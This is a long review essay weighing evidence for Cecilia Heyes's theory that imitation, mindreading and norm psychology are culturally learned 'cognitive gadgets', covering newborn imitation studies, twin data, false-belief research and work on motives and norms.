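This test is hard to pass because a gesture has to beat all ten comparisons. If a real effect had an 80% chance of showing up in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would show up in all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The comparisons are not independent because they use the same babies, so the true chance would be higher, but a weak tendency to imitate could still have failed the test. However, the three demonstrations that worked as well as the tongue at getting babies to stick out their tongues were all faces. Babies may simply stick out their tongues at interesting faces, although Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that the vocal gestures did not have this effect.

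Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in the study's design. They argued that 11 demonstrations in a row would tire a newborn, that some of the babies were drowsy, and that babies of this age cannot produce an "ee" sound. They also considered the demonstrations too short, since each gesture was shown for at most 30 seconds. An earlier review had found imitation in all the studies that showed a gesture for at least a minute, but in only 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less. They reanalysed the data and reported that babies had imitated sticking out the tongue at all four ages.

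The two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same data because they disagreed about how to analyse it. Pooling the comparisons could easily give a positive result for the tongue, since the babies had responded more to it than to most of the other demonstrations. Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues replied to the criticism in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (2019), and Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues answered them in *Eliciting imitation in early infancy* (2019). A follow-up, *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), calls the reanalysis "statistically liberal" and reports that the babies' early scores did not predict their later social behaviour. This counts against the idea that newborn imitation is the foundation of later social abilities, although the early scores were also very inconsistent between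 sessions, which would make them poor predictors even if the idea were right.

Even if babies do copy a protruding tongue, a response to one gesture is weak evidence for an inborn mechanism that can match any movement. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) reports that babies in their first three days selectively copied a protruding tongue, an upward tilt of the head and finger movements, a pattern that general excitement could not easily explain. However, the experimenters had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating, and the average demonstration lasted from 192 seconds for one action to 359 seconds for another. If they tended to stop just after a baby produced a match, imitation would look more common than it was.

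### Pooling the newborn studies

*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a meta-analysis by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than in the comparison conditions. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), which psychologists would call a medium to large effect. But the results varied widely between studies.

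Davis and colleagues tested whether 13 features of the methods could explain this variation. These included how long the adult demonstrated the gesture, how long the baby had to respond, how many gestures it saw, how alert it was, how it was supported, and whether it had already seen the experimenter's face. None had a significant effect overall. This weakens the argument that Oostenbroek and colleagues failed to find imitation because of their design, but does not rule it out. With only 26 papers, the analysis could have missed real effects, and more than half of the studies did not report whether babies had already seen the experimenter's face.

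The only factor that explained the variation was where the researchers worked. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation. They may share an effective technique that nobody has identified, or their expectations may have influenced how they ran and analysed their studies. Davis and colleagues say there is currently no evidence of such bias. All seven of them had also worked on the 2016 study, so the same question of bias applies to researchers who doubt newborn imitation.

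The less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers had not published small studies that found nothing. This suggests that the average of 0.68 is too high. Most of the individual results cluster around zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 225 of the 336 come from the 2016 study. Davis and colleagues recommend that independent laboratories with no stake in the answer run a large joint study and publish their plans in advance.

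After the 2016 results failed to show imitation in newborns, Heyes (2016) concluded in *Imitation* that humans learn to imitate and that the capacity is not inborn. But the absence of imitation at birth does not show that it is learned. Children are born without teeth and don't learn to grow them, and a mechanism for imitation could likewise mature later under genetic control. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation first appears at about six to eight months, and they attribute it to a combination of inborn and environmental influences. The newborn studies therefore remove what had seemed the best evidence for an inborn mechanism, but other evidence is needed to show that imitation is learned.

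### The twin evidence

Genes might also affect imitation at later ages. In *Origins of individual differences in imitation*, McEwen, Happé and colleagues (2007) studied 5,206 pairs of two-year-old twins in the United Kingdom. They attributed 30% of the variation in imitation to genetic differences, 42% to the twins' shared environment and 28% to factors unique to each twin.

This is the twin study that Del Giudice accused Heyes of misreporting. Heyes admitted the mistake and said she had confused the study with one on mindreading. Her correction seems to contain another error. She writes that the correlations for the two kinds of twins differed by 0.3, but under Falconer's formula this would make heritability 60%. A heritability of 30% implies correlations of about 0.72 for identical twins and 0.57 for fraternal twins, a difference of 0.15.

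The corrected figure does little to weaken Heyes's theory. McEwen and colleagues warned that the genes might affect perception, attention or motivation rather than imitation itself, and Heyes already includes inherited attention and motivation in her starter kit. McEwen and colleagues also suggest that parents who encourage imitation may encourage language and pretend play too, which fits the large contribution of the shared environment.

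### What training adults can show

Heyes relies much more on experiments that change imitation by changing experience. Many of them measure automatic imitation, the tendency to make a movement faster while watching the same movement than while watching a different one. Adults usually do not imitate robots the way they imitate people. Heyes describes work by Clare Press and colleagues in which people briefly practised making the same movements as a robot while watching it. Afterwards, they imitated the robot as much as other people.

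Training can also reverse imitation. When people watch someone move an index finger, their own index finger muscles normally become easier to activate. Researchers can measure this by applying a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement and recording how strongly each muscle twitches. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes used this method in a 2007 study. They trained people to move the little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After the training, watching an index finger move had more effect on the little finger muscles, and watching a little finger move had more effect on the index finger muscles.

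These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed device that always matches like with like. In both experiments the adults' responses followed the pairings they had experienced, and in the second the pairings were mismatched. But an inborn device could match movements correctly at first and then adjust to experience. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see to one side soon learn to reach accurately again, yet this doesn't show that newborns have no inherited coordination of eye and hand.

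Heyes accepts that training studies do not prove how imitation develops. She argues that her theory best explains their results, because it predicted them and the theory of an inborn device has difficulty accommodating them. This is a fair argument against a rigid device, but a weaker one against the mixed accounts, which also predict that experience changes imitation. Training adults, who already have years of practice, also cannot show whether babies find matching links easier to learn. The experiments establish that associative learning can create and reverse the links her theory requires, but studies of babies are needed to find out whether they normally acquire their first links this way.

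### Limits that reveal how people learned

Heyes also bases her argument on what people cannot imitate. A mechanism may fail in ways that reflect how it developed, and psychologists call such failures signature limits. For example, someone who learned English entirely from books may have a large vocabulary but mispronounce common words, and those mistakes are evidence of how they learned.

Geoffrey Bird and Heyes looked for a limit of this kind in 2005. People watched a model press keys in a complex sequence. They could reproduce the sequence if they placed their fingers on the same keys as the model had, but not if they crossed their hands or used their thumbs instead of their fingers. They had apparently learned which fingers to move rather than which keys to press. Associative sequence learning predicts this, because each link connects the sight of a particular body part with a command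 to move that same part.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people store the sequence in an abstract form that any part of the body can use, but weaker evidence about whether the links are learned. The inborn device that Meltzoff and Moore propose also represents which body part is moving, so it too might fail to transfer a sequence from fingers to thumbs. A limit on imitation helps show where the ability comes from only if it matches the learner's own experience. On Heyes's theory, a child should be good at copying movements she has had the right experience with and poor at copying others, even if both are equally easy to perform.

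### Evidence from infants

Carina de Klerk and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2018 study of four-month-olds. They measured tiny muscle responses while the babies watched facial and hand movements, and observed how often mothers imitated their babies' faces during play. Babies whose mothers imitated them more showed more mimicry of faces, but not of hands. The study also found preliminary evidence that mimicry of hands was associated with how much the babies looked at their own hands. Babies who were simply more sociable or attentive would be expected to mimic both kinds of movement more.

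In a 2023 study by Samuel Essler, Markus Paulus and colleagues, babies whose mothers imitated them more at 14 months were better at imitating by 18 months. The order of events fits Heyes's theory, but parents may also imitate more when a baby responds well to it, and the genes that parents and children share could affect both the mother's imitation and the baby's.

An experiment could avoid these problems by asking randomly chosen parents to imitate one of their baby's facial gestures often and another rarely, with the gestures swapped in half of the families. If babies later copied the first gesture better, neither shared genes nor a generally sociable temperament could explain the difference. Researchers would also need to know how often adults imitate babies in ordinary life and in societies where adults seldom play face to face with them. Heyes agrees with Andrew Whiten that more such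 information would be valuable. Even if the experiment showed that being imitated helps babies learn to imitate, Powell could still be right that children learn this without any cultural selection for better imitators.

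## Mindreading: taught through conversation or present before it

Mindreading is harder to test than imitation because nobody can see a belief to check whether a child has identified it correctly. Psychologists therefore use stories in which a character has a false belief. A child who considers the belief will make a different prediction from one who considers only the facts.

In the best-known story, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Researchers ask children where Maxi will look when he comes back for his chocolate. Most three-year-olds choose the green cupboard, where the chocolate is. By the age of four or five, most Western children choose the blue one. Researchers now also give written versions of this false-belief task to language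 models.

A child who gives a wrong answer may still have an idea of belief. Strickland and Jacob point out in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that a three-year-old may be unable to suppress her own knowledge of where the object is, or may misunderstand what the adult is asking.

### The comparison with reading

Many psychologists think mindreading is inborn because it depends on particular areas of the brain and because autism, which often affects it, is heritable. Heyes and Frith, in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), replied that reading print also has dedicated areas of cortex and that dyslexia is heritable. Both skills recover meaning from signs, and both vary between cultures around a common core. Dedicated brain areas and heritability therefore can't show that mindreading is inborn unless they also show that reading is.

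Heyes thinks this comparison removes some reasons for believing in an inborn mechanism for mindreading, but that other evidence is needed to show that people learn it from one another.

Strickland and Jacob think the comparison between mindreading and reading print fails because Dehaene's work suggests which older visual mechanisms the brain reuses for print, but nobody has similar evidence that the areas involved in mindreading evolved for something else. Heyes answers that both genes and culture can build complex mechanisms only by adjusting existing parts, so knowing which parts went into mindreading would not show whether genes or culture built it. Her co-author Chris Frith suggests some candidates for these parts, including the brain system that learns the value of objects, which also responds when we watch other people approach or avoid them.

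Strickland and Jacob make a better argument when they point out that whole societies have lived without writing, but no one has found a society whose healthy adults cannot ascribe beliefs and desires. Heyes thinks anthropologists' reports leave open whether everyone shares the Western understanding of the mind. Even so, an inherited mechanism would produce a universal core of mindreading. We would also expect one if people everywhere talk to children about what others want and think.

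*Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that a purely inherited mechanism cannot easily explain why mindreading varies between cultures and is often inaccurate, and that a purely cultural account has the opposite problem. The inaccuracy also counts against Heyes's argument by elimination, which assumes mindreading works well.

### Whether mindreading has a code

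Learning to read means learning a code that links letters to sounds. The psychologist Ian Apperly, in a commentary on Heyes's précis, argues that mindreading has no such code. People can think about the beliefs of someone who is absent, dead or imaginary, so there may be no signs to decode. No one has managed to write down the rules that connect mental states with one another and with behaviour, beyond platitudes. Statistical models of mindreading are promising when a scenario allows only a few possible mental states, but Apperly doubts they would work in realistic situations.

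When a colleague leaves a meeting early, she may be bored, offended or about to miss a train. Choosing between these explanations may require knowing the timetable, what somebody said to her that morning and how people in that office usually behave. Apperly thinks mindreading does resemble reading in this respect, because a skilled reader also uses background knowledge to go well beyond the words on the page and work out what is happening. On his view, the main thing children get from their culture is a long apprenticeship in thinking like a mindreader.

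Heyes's theory can accommodate much of this. She holds that children learn concepts such as belief, as well as generalisations about how mental states relate to behaviour and to the world. These generalisations can be useful without forming a code. Apperly's proposal is also cultural, so he disagrees with Heyes more about what children learn than about where they learn it.

But his objection makes it harder to say what the gadget is. Nobody has described what mindreading computes as precisely as psychologists can describe reading aloud. If most of the skill is knowing a lot about people, then much of it is grist for a cognitive mechanism rather than a mechanism itself.

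### Signers in Nicaragua

Children might learn about minds by examining their own thoughts and assuming that other people's are similar. They might form their own theories and test them against what people do, as scientists would. Or they might learn from what other people tell them. A rare natural experiment distinguishes the last possibility from the other two.

Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils created a simple one, and younger pupils enriched it as they learned it. In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave signers a false-belief task that required little language. Older signers, who had learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states, did worse than those who had learned it later, when it had more.

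The older signers had had about ten more years than the younger group to examine their own minds and observe other people. If either activity were enough, they should have done at least as well as the younger signers. Pyers and Senghas also followed the signers for two years. Those whose language developed over that time also improved on the task, so people who had reached adulthood without the ability could still acquire it.

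The comparison has weaknesses, because the groups were small and differed in more than their vocabulary. A richer language has more ways of putting one statement inside another, as in "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", and this grammar might matter more than the word "thinks". Having little language in childhood may also harm memory and self-control, which the task requires. The improvement over two years makes this explanation less likely, because the signers' childhood exposure to language could not have changed in that time. Language may also have helped the signers follow the story or keep track of it, rather than giving them the concept of belief.

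### Children in Samoa and elsewhere

In parts of the Pacific, people commonly believe that nobody can know what another person thinks or feels. Mayer and Träuble (2013) gave a false-belief task to more than 300 Samoan children between 3 and 14 years old. Most did not pass until they were about eight, several years later than Western children usually do. Heyes would expect this kind of difference if children learn about beliefs from conversation.

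However, the same custom might affect the test, since a child who has learned not to speculate about other people's thoughts may hesitate to do so for a researcher. Frith describes research in Japan suggesting that this matters. Japanese children also pass the spoken task later than Western children. When an adult asks why a character searched in the wrong place for his chocolate, the children tend to mention where the chocolate was, or a promise he had made, rather than what he believed. Yet they showed no delay when they could answer by pointing to where he would go. Frith concludes that culture affects how children explain behaviour more than how they predict it.

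The order in which children learn about the mind also varies between cultures. In a study by Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues (2011), children in Iran tended to understand that a person can lack knowledge before they understood that people can hold different opinions, while children in Australia showed the reverse order. Strickland and Jacob accept this finding but think it shows only that cultures draw attention to different aspects of the mind. The finding is compatible with an inherited mechanism that develops at different speeds for different purposes, though Heyes's theory gives a more direct reason to expect it.

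### What training and conversation add

Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) tested how language affects three-year-olds' performance on false-belief tasks by varying what the children heard. Some children handled deceptive objects, which looked like one thing but were another. They did not improve if there was hardly any talk about the objects, but they did if an adult discussed the two ways of seeing each one, even without using words for mental states. Other children saw no deceptive objects but improved after hearing sentences that put one statement inside another. Children who received both kinds of language improved most.

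This is better evidence of cause than the comparisons between societies, because the researchers controlled the input. But it doesn't show how much of the ability came from the lessons. The children had only three training sessions and were approaching the age at which most pass without training, so the lessons may have helped them use an idea of belief they already had.

It is also unclear how closely ordinary conversation resembles teaching. Morin calls Heyes's view of explicit cultural training rather extreme, and Strickland and Jacob see no evidence that adults laboriously teach children to ascribe beliefs. Heyes replies that adults can teach without thinking of themselves as teachers, by arranging a child's experience so that easy mental states come before hard ones and by explaining in passing what words such as "want" and "think" refer to.

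Jacob then asked what makes a mental state easy. Heyes and Frith had proposed that desires are easy because children are always trying to satisfy their own, and emotions because they show in the face. He doubts that these explanations are consistent, since one relies on self-knowledge and the other on watching behaviour. He also points out that an observer has to reason backwards from an action to its cause to identify a desire, but may only need to notice that someone can see an object to work out what she believes about it. The research on what parents say to children does not depend on the answer, but the theory needs an explanation of why some lessons have to come first.

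### Twins and genes

If children learn to read minds mainly from the people around them, differences in mindreading should depend more on children's homes than on their genes. Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old British twins. Heyes reports that the identical twins were no more alike than the fraternal twins, which implies a heritability of about zero by Falconer's formula. Children's scores were strongly associated with their verbal ability and their family's socioeconomic status.

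In an earlier study of 119 pairs of three-year-olds, Hughes and Alexandra Cutting had attributed most of the variation to genes. The later study was much larger and therefore more precise, but its children were older, and the influence of genes may change with age.

In 2018, Varun Warrier and colleagues analysed genomic data from more than 88,000 adults who had taken the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, which asks people to choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. Common genetic variants accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. In a separate sample of twins, heritability was 28%. These figures differ from the result from five-year-olds but do not contradict it, because the test depends on vocabulary and recognising emotions, and people can do well in it without understanding false beliefs.

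Del Giudice pointed out in *Cognitive gadgets* that heritability figures cannot show where mindreading comes from. But Hughes's result is good evidence that home life affects how well five-year-olds do on these tasks.

### Can anyone learn from others without reading minds?

Strickland and Jacob also argue that Heyes's theory is circular. To learn from a teacher, they say, a pupil must recognise that the teacher intends to tell her something, and recognising an intention is already mindreading. They conclude that cultural learning depends on mindreading and so cannot produce it. The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who analysed communication as intending to affect people through their recognition of that intention.

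Heyes rejects the claim that cultural learning always requires mindreading. Animals and people learn much from others who have no intention of teaching them. She also cites the philosopher Richard Moore, who argues that communication can begin when people have a basic understanding of what others are trying to do and keep some track of what others have seen. Simple communication could then improve mindreading, which could in turn make richer communication possible. Heyes admits that from a distance such a process "looks an awful lot like circularity", but it is not circular if each step needs only the abilities that the previous one produced.

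Sperber thinks one of those steps is missing. To represent that the cat is on the mat, a creature needs a way to represent cats and mats. To represent that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, it must use that same representation in a new way, as the content of someone else's thought. Sperber has never seen an explanation of how anyone could learn to do this. He compares teaching this ability to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours.

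Language offers the beginning of an answer. The sentence "Leila thinks the cat is on the mat" contains the sentence "the cat is on the mat", and the longer sentence can be true even when the shorter one is false. A child who learns to use such sentences has a model of how one representation can contain another. Lohmann and Tomasello's results fit this idea, since practice with such sentences alone improved children's scores. This does not yet explain how the brain does it, but neither does the claim that genes supply the ability.

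### Evidence from infants and apes

If infants could read minds before anyone talked to them about beliefs, there would be no need to explain how conversation teaches mindreading. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants can. They showed 56 infants, aged 15 months, an actor who put a toy in one of two boxes. Sometimes the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing it. In those cases, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the box where she had last seen it. Psychologists often take longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected, so the infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

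*Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) used an eye tracker and found that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where an actor with a false belief ought to search before the actor searched there. Ágnes Kovács and colleagues (2010) found that even seven-month-olds were affected by what a cartoon onlooker had seen. When a screen dropped to show that a ball was missing, the infants looked longer if the onlooker had reason to think the ball was still there, although the infants themselves had seen it leave.

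Clark Barrett and colleagues (2013) found much the same results outside Western families, using looking tasks with young children in rural communities in Ecuador, Fiji and China. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume moved something while a man was out of sight. When the man returned, the apes tended to look first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find it, although apes do not hold conversations about beliefs.

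A more recent study, *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), used toddlers' choices instead of how long they looked, in experiments with 118 children aged 15 months. The children watched a character who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box. The toys then changed places, and two other characters each opened a box. If those two had seen the switch, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If they had not seen it, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, and who had evidently meant to help but failed.

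One study of deaf infants supports Heyes instead. Marek Meristo and colleagues (2012) compared hearing infants with deaf infants of hearing parents, who usually have less access to conversation. All were between 17 and 26 months old. The hearing infants were better at anticipating where a character with a false belief would search, but the groups did not differ clearly when the belief was true. The study included few deaf infants, but it suggests that conversation may affect even the abilities that looking tasks measure.

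### One system, two systems or none

Researchers interpret the infant results in three main ways.

| Interpretation | What infants are doing | Why three-year-olds fail the spoken task | Can mindreading be a gadget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous system | Ascribing beliefs, as adults do | The task makes other demands on them | No |
| Two systems | Tracking some mental states quickly, within limits | The flexible system develops later | The later system can |
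| Submentalising | Responding to general features of the scene | They have not yet learned about beliefs | Yes |

Baillargeon and her colleagues favour one continuous system. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) argue that infants expect people to act consistently with their mental states. Scott and Baillargeon write in *Early False-Belief Understanding* (2017) that infants show this understanding within the first year of life in tasks that do not rely on the traditional questions.

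Frith prefers the theory of two systems, which Apperly developed with the philosopher Stephen Butterfill. An early system quickly tracks things such as where someone last saw an object, and a later one lets people reason about beliefs and explain them. Frith points out that a second mental task interferes with deliberate mindreading but not with the quick kind. Some autistic adults pass spoken mindreading tasks but do not anticipate with their eye movements what a mistaken person will do. If a single mechanism did both jobs, it would be surprising for someone to have the harder ability without the easier one.

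Heyes, unlike her co-author, thinks infants are "submentalising", by which she means that general processes such as attention and memory respond to colours, shapes and movements in a way that looks like mindreading. The infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's study had last seen the actor, the toy and one particular box together. When the actor reached into the other box, they saw a new combination, and infants look longer at new things.

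Experiments with blindfolds are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold to wear and others a see-through one that looked the same. All of them then saw an actor's toy disappear while she was blindfolded. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked as though they expected her to search where the toy had been. The scene was the same for both groups, so its colours and movements cannot explain the difference. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in apes that had experienced either a see-through or an opaque barrier. Woo's findings are also hard to explain by novelty alone, because the toddlers' preference depended on what the characters had seen.

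### What happened when others repeated the studies

This argument depends on the original results being reliable, and many attempts to repeat them have failed. A manuscript in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) describes these attempts. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy examined 65 published and unpublished studies and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes, whatever the method. Two laboratories later repeated the 2007 experiment with a large sample and help from some of the original researchers, but could not reproduce its result.

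Before the main test, these studies show a few simple scenes to check that viewers look ahead to where a person is going. In some of the failures, many participants did not look ahead even in these scenes. If people are not anticipating actions at all, their eye movements cannot reveal what they think the actor believes.

The ManyBabies 2 collaboration set out to fix this. It included researchers who had reported positive results, others who had failed to repeat them, and people with different theories. They made new animated films in which one character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In a pilot study, 68% of first looks among 65 toddlers went to the correct exit, compared with 69% among adults, so the films did get viewers to anticipate the action.

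The main study tested something simpler than false belief. The fleeing character hid in one box and then moved to the other. The pursuer saw the move in one version, but was outside and missed it in the other. Viewers who kept track of whether the pursuer knew the hiding place should look towards the correct exit more when it knew than when it did not.

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults clearly distinguished a knowledgeable pursuer from an ignorant one, but the toddlers did not do so in the predicted way.

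The sample was probably large enough to detect a difference of the expected size. Before collecting data, the team simulated the study with 440 toddlers, assuming that the pursuer's knowledge changed the share of time spent looking at the correct exit by 5 to 20 percentage points. All 119 simulations produced strong evidence of the difference. The study could still have missed a smaller effect.

The researchers had also warned in advance that a negative result would be hard to interpret. They wanted to be able to adapt the films later to test false beliefs, so they made the events more complicated than a test of knowledge required. Toddlers may have lost track of a character that hid twice. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted help getting a toy gave their parent more information about where it was if the parent had not seen someone put it away. Children of this age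 therefore seem able to take some account of what another person has seen, at least when they want something from that person.

The failed replications most weaken the theory of one continuous system, because it depends most on infants understanding false beliefs. They also weaken the case for an early second system, which should track what a pursuer has seen. They do not refute either theory, because ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs or infants under 18 months, and did not use the methods of Onishi and Baillargeon or of Woo. Submentalising gains little from the failures, because it explains why infants appear to read minds and has nothing to explain if they do not appear to.

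Heyes's broader theory is in a stronger position because it requires only that people learn the deliberate kind of mindreading from others. The adults' success in ManyBabies 2 is compatible with this, since they had spent decades in conversation. But conversation has influenced toddlers too. In another of Zimmer's studies, 199 children aged 27 months already distinguished "know" from "think" when researchers measured where they looked, and they preferred the speaker who sounded certain. Children begin to learn the vocabulary of belief well before most of them can say where Maxi will look for his chocolate. To find out what infants understand without help from language, researchers would have to test them before this learning starts, with methods that give the same result in more than one laboratory.

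## Human motives and norms: what is inherited and what is learned

The evidence on imitation and mindreading concerns what people can do but doesn't explain why they want to do it. A child who can copy a dance step still needs a reason to copy it. In the theory Heyes set out in 2018, much of that motivation is inherited, because the genetic starter kit she describes includes tolerance of other people and pleasure in their responses. People could therefore learn all their distinctively human abilities and still inherit the motives for using them.

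### Four kinds of motive

An innate-style drive exists before learning and makes certain things rewarding in many situations. Hunger is one example, and a baby's pleasure at a smile is probably another. People acquire other motives during their lives, and the same action can come from any of several motives. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) illustrates this with Victorian children, who had to stand whenever an adult came into the room.

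| Kind of motive | Example | If adults no longer cared whether children stood |
|---|---|---|
| Innate-style drive | A child enjoys an adult's smile | She would still enjoy smiles and would seek them in other ways |
| Goal held only as a means | She stands up to get a smile or avoid a scolding | She would stop once she noticed the change |
| Learned preference | She has come to enjoy standing up in itself | She would carry on, at least for a while |
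| Internalised norm | She thinks children ought to stand, feels guilty if she does not, and disapproves of those who stay seated | She would carry on and expect other children to do the same |

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, separate means from ends with a simple model of choice. A person has beliefs about what each action leads to, and a separate scale of how desirable each outcome is in itself. The value of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of

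probability of the outcome × desirability of the outcome

Suppose a child thinks that opening the fridge has a 90% chance of getting her some chocolate, which is worth 10 to her. Opening the fridge is then worth 9. If she stops liking chocolate, opening the fridge becomes worthless too, because it was only a means of getting chocolate.

Something that starts as a means can become an end. In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats saw a cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill, which normally puts rats off the food. When the rats could later press a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly. If the illness had removed the appeal of the sugar, the cue must have become rewarding in itself, a process psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

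Children can also acquire goals by watching others. In another experiment, rewarding correct responses with plastic discs improved the performance of children aged three to five only after they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that the children worked out their peers' goal and adopted it. The discs may instead have become more noticeable, but either way the children came to work for something that had not previously motivated them. Wanting something for its own sake is therefore weak evidence that the motive is inborn.

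### The case for an inherited psychology of norms

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists ways people enforce norms, from disapproving body language to gossip, ostracism and violence. In 2011 Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that natural selection has given humans a psychology specialised for norms. Their argument applies the feedback loop of dual-inheritance theory to motives. Once groups had norms, people who broke them suffered for it, so genes spread that helped people recognise norms and want to follow them. On this view, people genetically inherit the mechanisms for learning and applying rules, but get the rules themselves, such as whether cousins may marry, from their culture.

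The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published the most detailed model of these mechanisms in 2006. It has two inherited parts. One detects behaviour that suggests a norm and works out the rule. The other stores the rule and produces a desire to obey it and to punish people who break it.

Supporters of an inherited norm psychology point out that every known society has norms and that norms make large-scale cooperation possible. Norms also appear early in childhood. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who shares unfairly with another person. People also seem to follow norms for their own sake. In laboratory games, adults give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet again, and they pay to punish cheats who will never find out they were punished.

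Heyes thinks each of these findings has other explanations. Societies facing similar problems could arrive at similar solutions, and a skill such as reading can be important even though nobody inherits a mechanism for it. Adults also unintentionally give children many clues about norms. For example, when Western parents discuss picture books with their children, they mention fairness more often to explain why people should help members of their own group than to explain why they should help outsiders.

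Heyes also cites evidence against the inherited model. She argues that a mechanism dedicated to norms should not confuse what is common with what is right, yet both children and adults do this. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". In another study, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended both on how long stagnars usually were and on which lengths were good for hunting. A defender of the inherited model could answer that common behaviour is usually acceptable, so the confusion did our ancestors little harm. She replies that this is a fudge unless someone can say when the error was useful and show that people make it in those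 conditions today.

The other evidence comes from punishment outside the laboratory. When nobody is watching, Westerners rarely accept a loss to punish someone who has wronged a third person. People in small-scale societies seldom do so unless the victim is a relative. Players who punish in laboratory games may be trying to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. This evidence weakens the case for a strong inherited desire to punish, but it does not rule out a weaker one, because people may want to punish and hold back for fear of retaliation.

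### General learning and a gadget for norms

Heyes's alternative starts from three kinds of behaviour: complying with norms, enforcing them, and commenting on what people ought to do. She thinks young children comply and enforce using only implicit processes, which are fast, mostly unconscious and shared with other animals. Commentary requires explicit processes, which are slower and more deliberate. On her account, these make up a cognitive gadget.

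Reinforcement learning explains early compliance. A toddler who gets a hug for giving away a toy becomes more likely to give, just as she learns to reach because reaching gets her toys. After enough smiles and hugs, giving can become enjoyable in itself through conditioned reinforcement. It can also become a habit, which no longer depends on any reward.

Early enforcement can be simpler still. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and feel uneasy when something unexpected happens. Behaviour that follows a norm is usually common, so a child feels comfortable and is friendly when she sees it, but becomes uneasy and unfriendly when she sees something unusual. Her reactions reward people who follow the norm and punish those who don't, even if she doesn't know the norm exists or intend to change anyone's behaviour.

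Brain research offers some support for the idea that people learn norms through general learning, driven by ordinary reward processes. When people discover that others share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds as it does to food or money. But this does not show that people learn to find agreement rewarding. That preference could come from the inherited pleasure in social responses.

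In middle childhood, explicit processes become more influential. A child who has shared toys to get smiles begins to understand that people expect her to share, and that this is why they smile or scold. Heyes thinks children build this understanding from mindreading and general reasoning, with the help of conversation. They learn from other people both particular norms and how to think and feel about norms in general. Heyes says the result could be called a "cognitive-motivational" gadget because it includes feelings, such as guilt, that make people want to comply.

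Her evidence for a cultural origin is that this kind of thinking varies with what children experience:

- Children in China favour people who have helped others by the age of three, while children in Germany do so at five.
- Western children whose parents use more auxiliary verbs, a class that includes "must" and "should", use more of them too.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult.
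- Among 10- to 15-year-olds, those whose parents and friends ask for their opinions and check that they have understood make more progress in moral reasoning.

Most of these findings are correlations, which could partly reflect the genes that parents and children share. Supporters of an inherited norm psychology also expect culture to affect which norms children learn and how soon. The study of six-year-olds is better evidence of cause, since explaining the story changed what the children understood. But it measured a brief improvement, not the development of a new mechanism.

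### Why children copy pointless actions

Children often copy actions that plainly serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. Some researchers think children do this because they inherit a drive to act like the rest of their group. Heyes thinks they copy because adults have often rewarded them for it, and because repeating what they have just seen produces a familiar result.

Heyes explains children's protests against puppets in the same way. When a puppet unexpectedly departs from the adult's example, a child who feels uneasy tries to restore the familiar arrangement. The child may shout "No!" because she has learned that the word makes people stop. Heyes doubts that the child is stating a rule, since the child has seen only one person perform the action, and only once.

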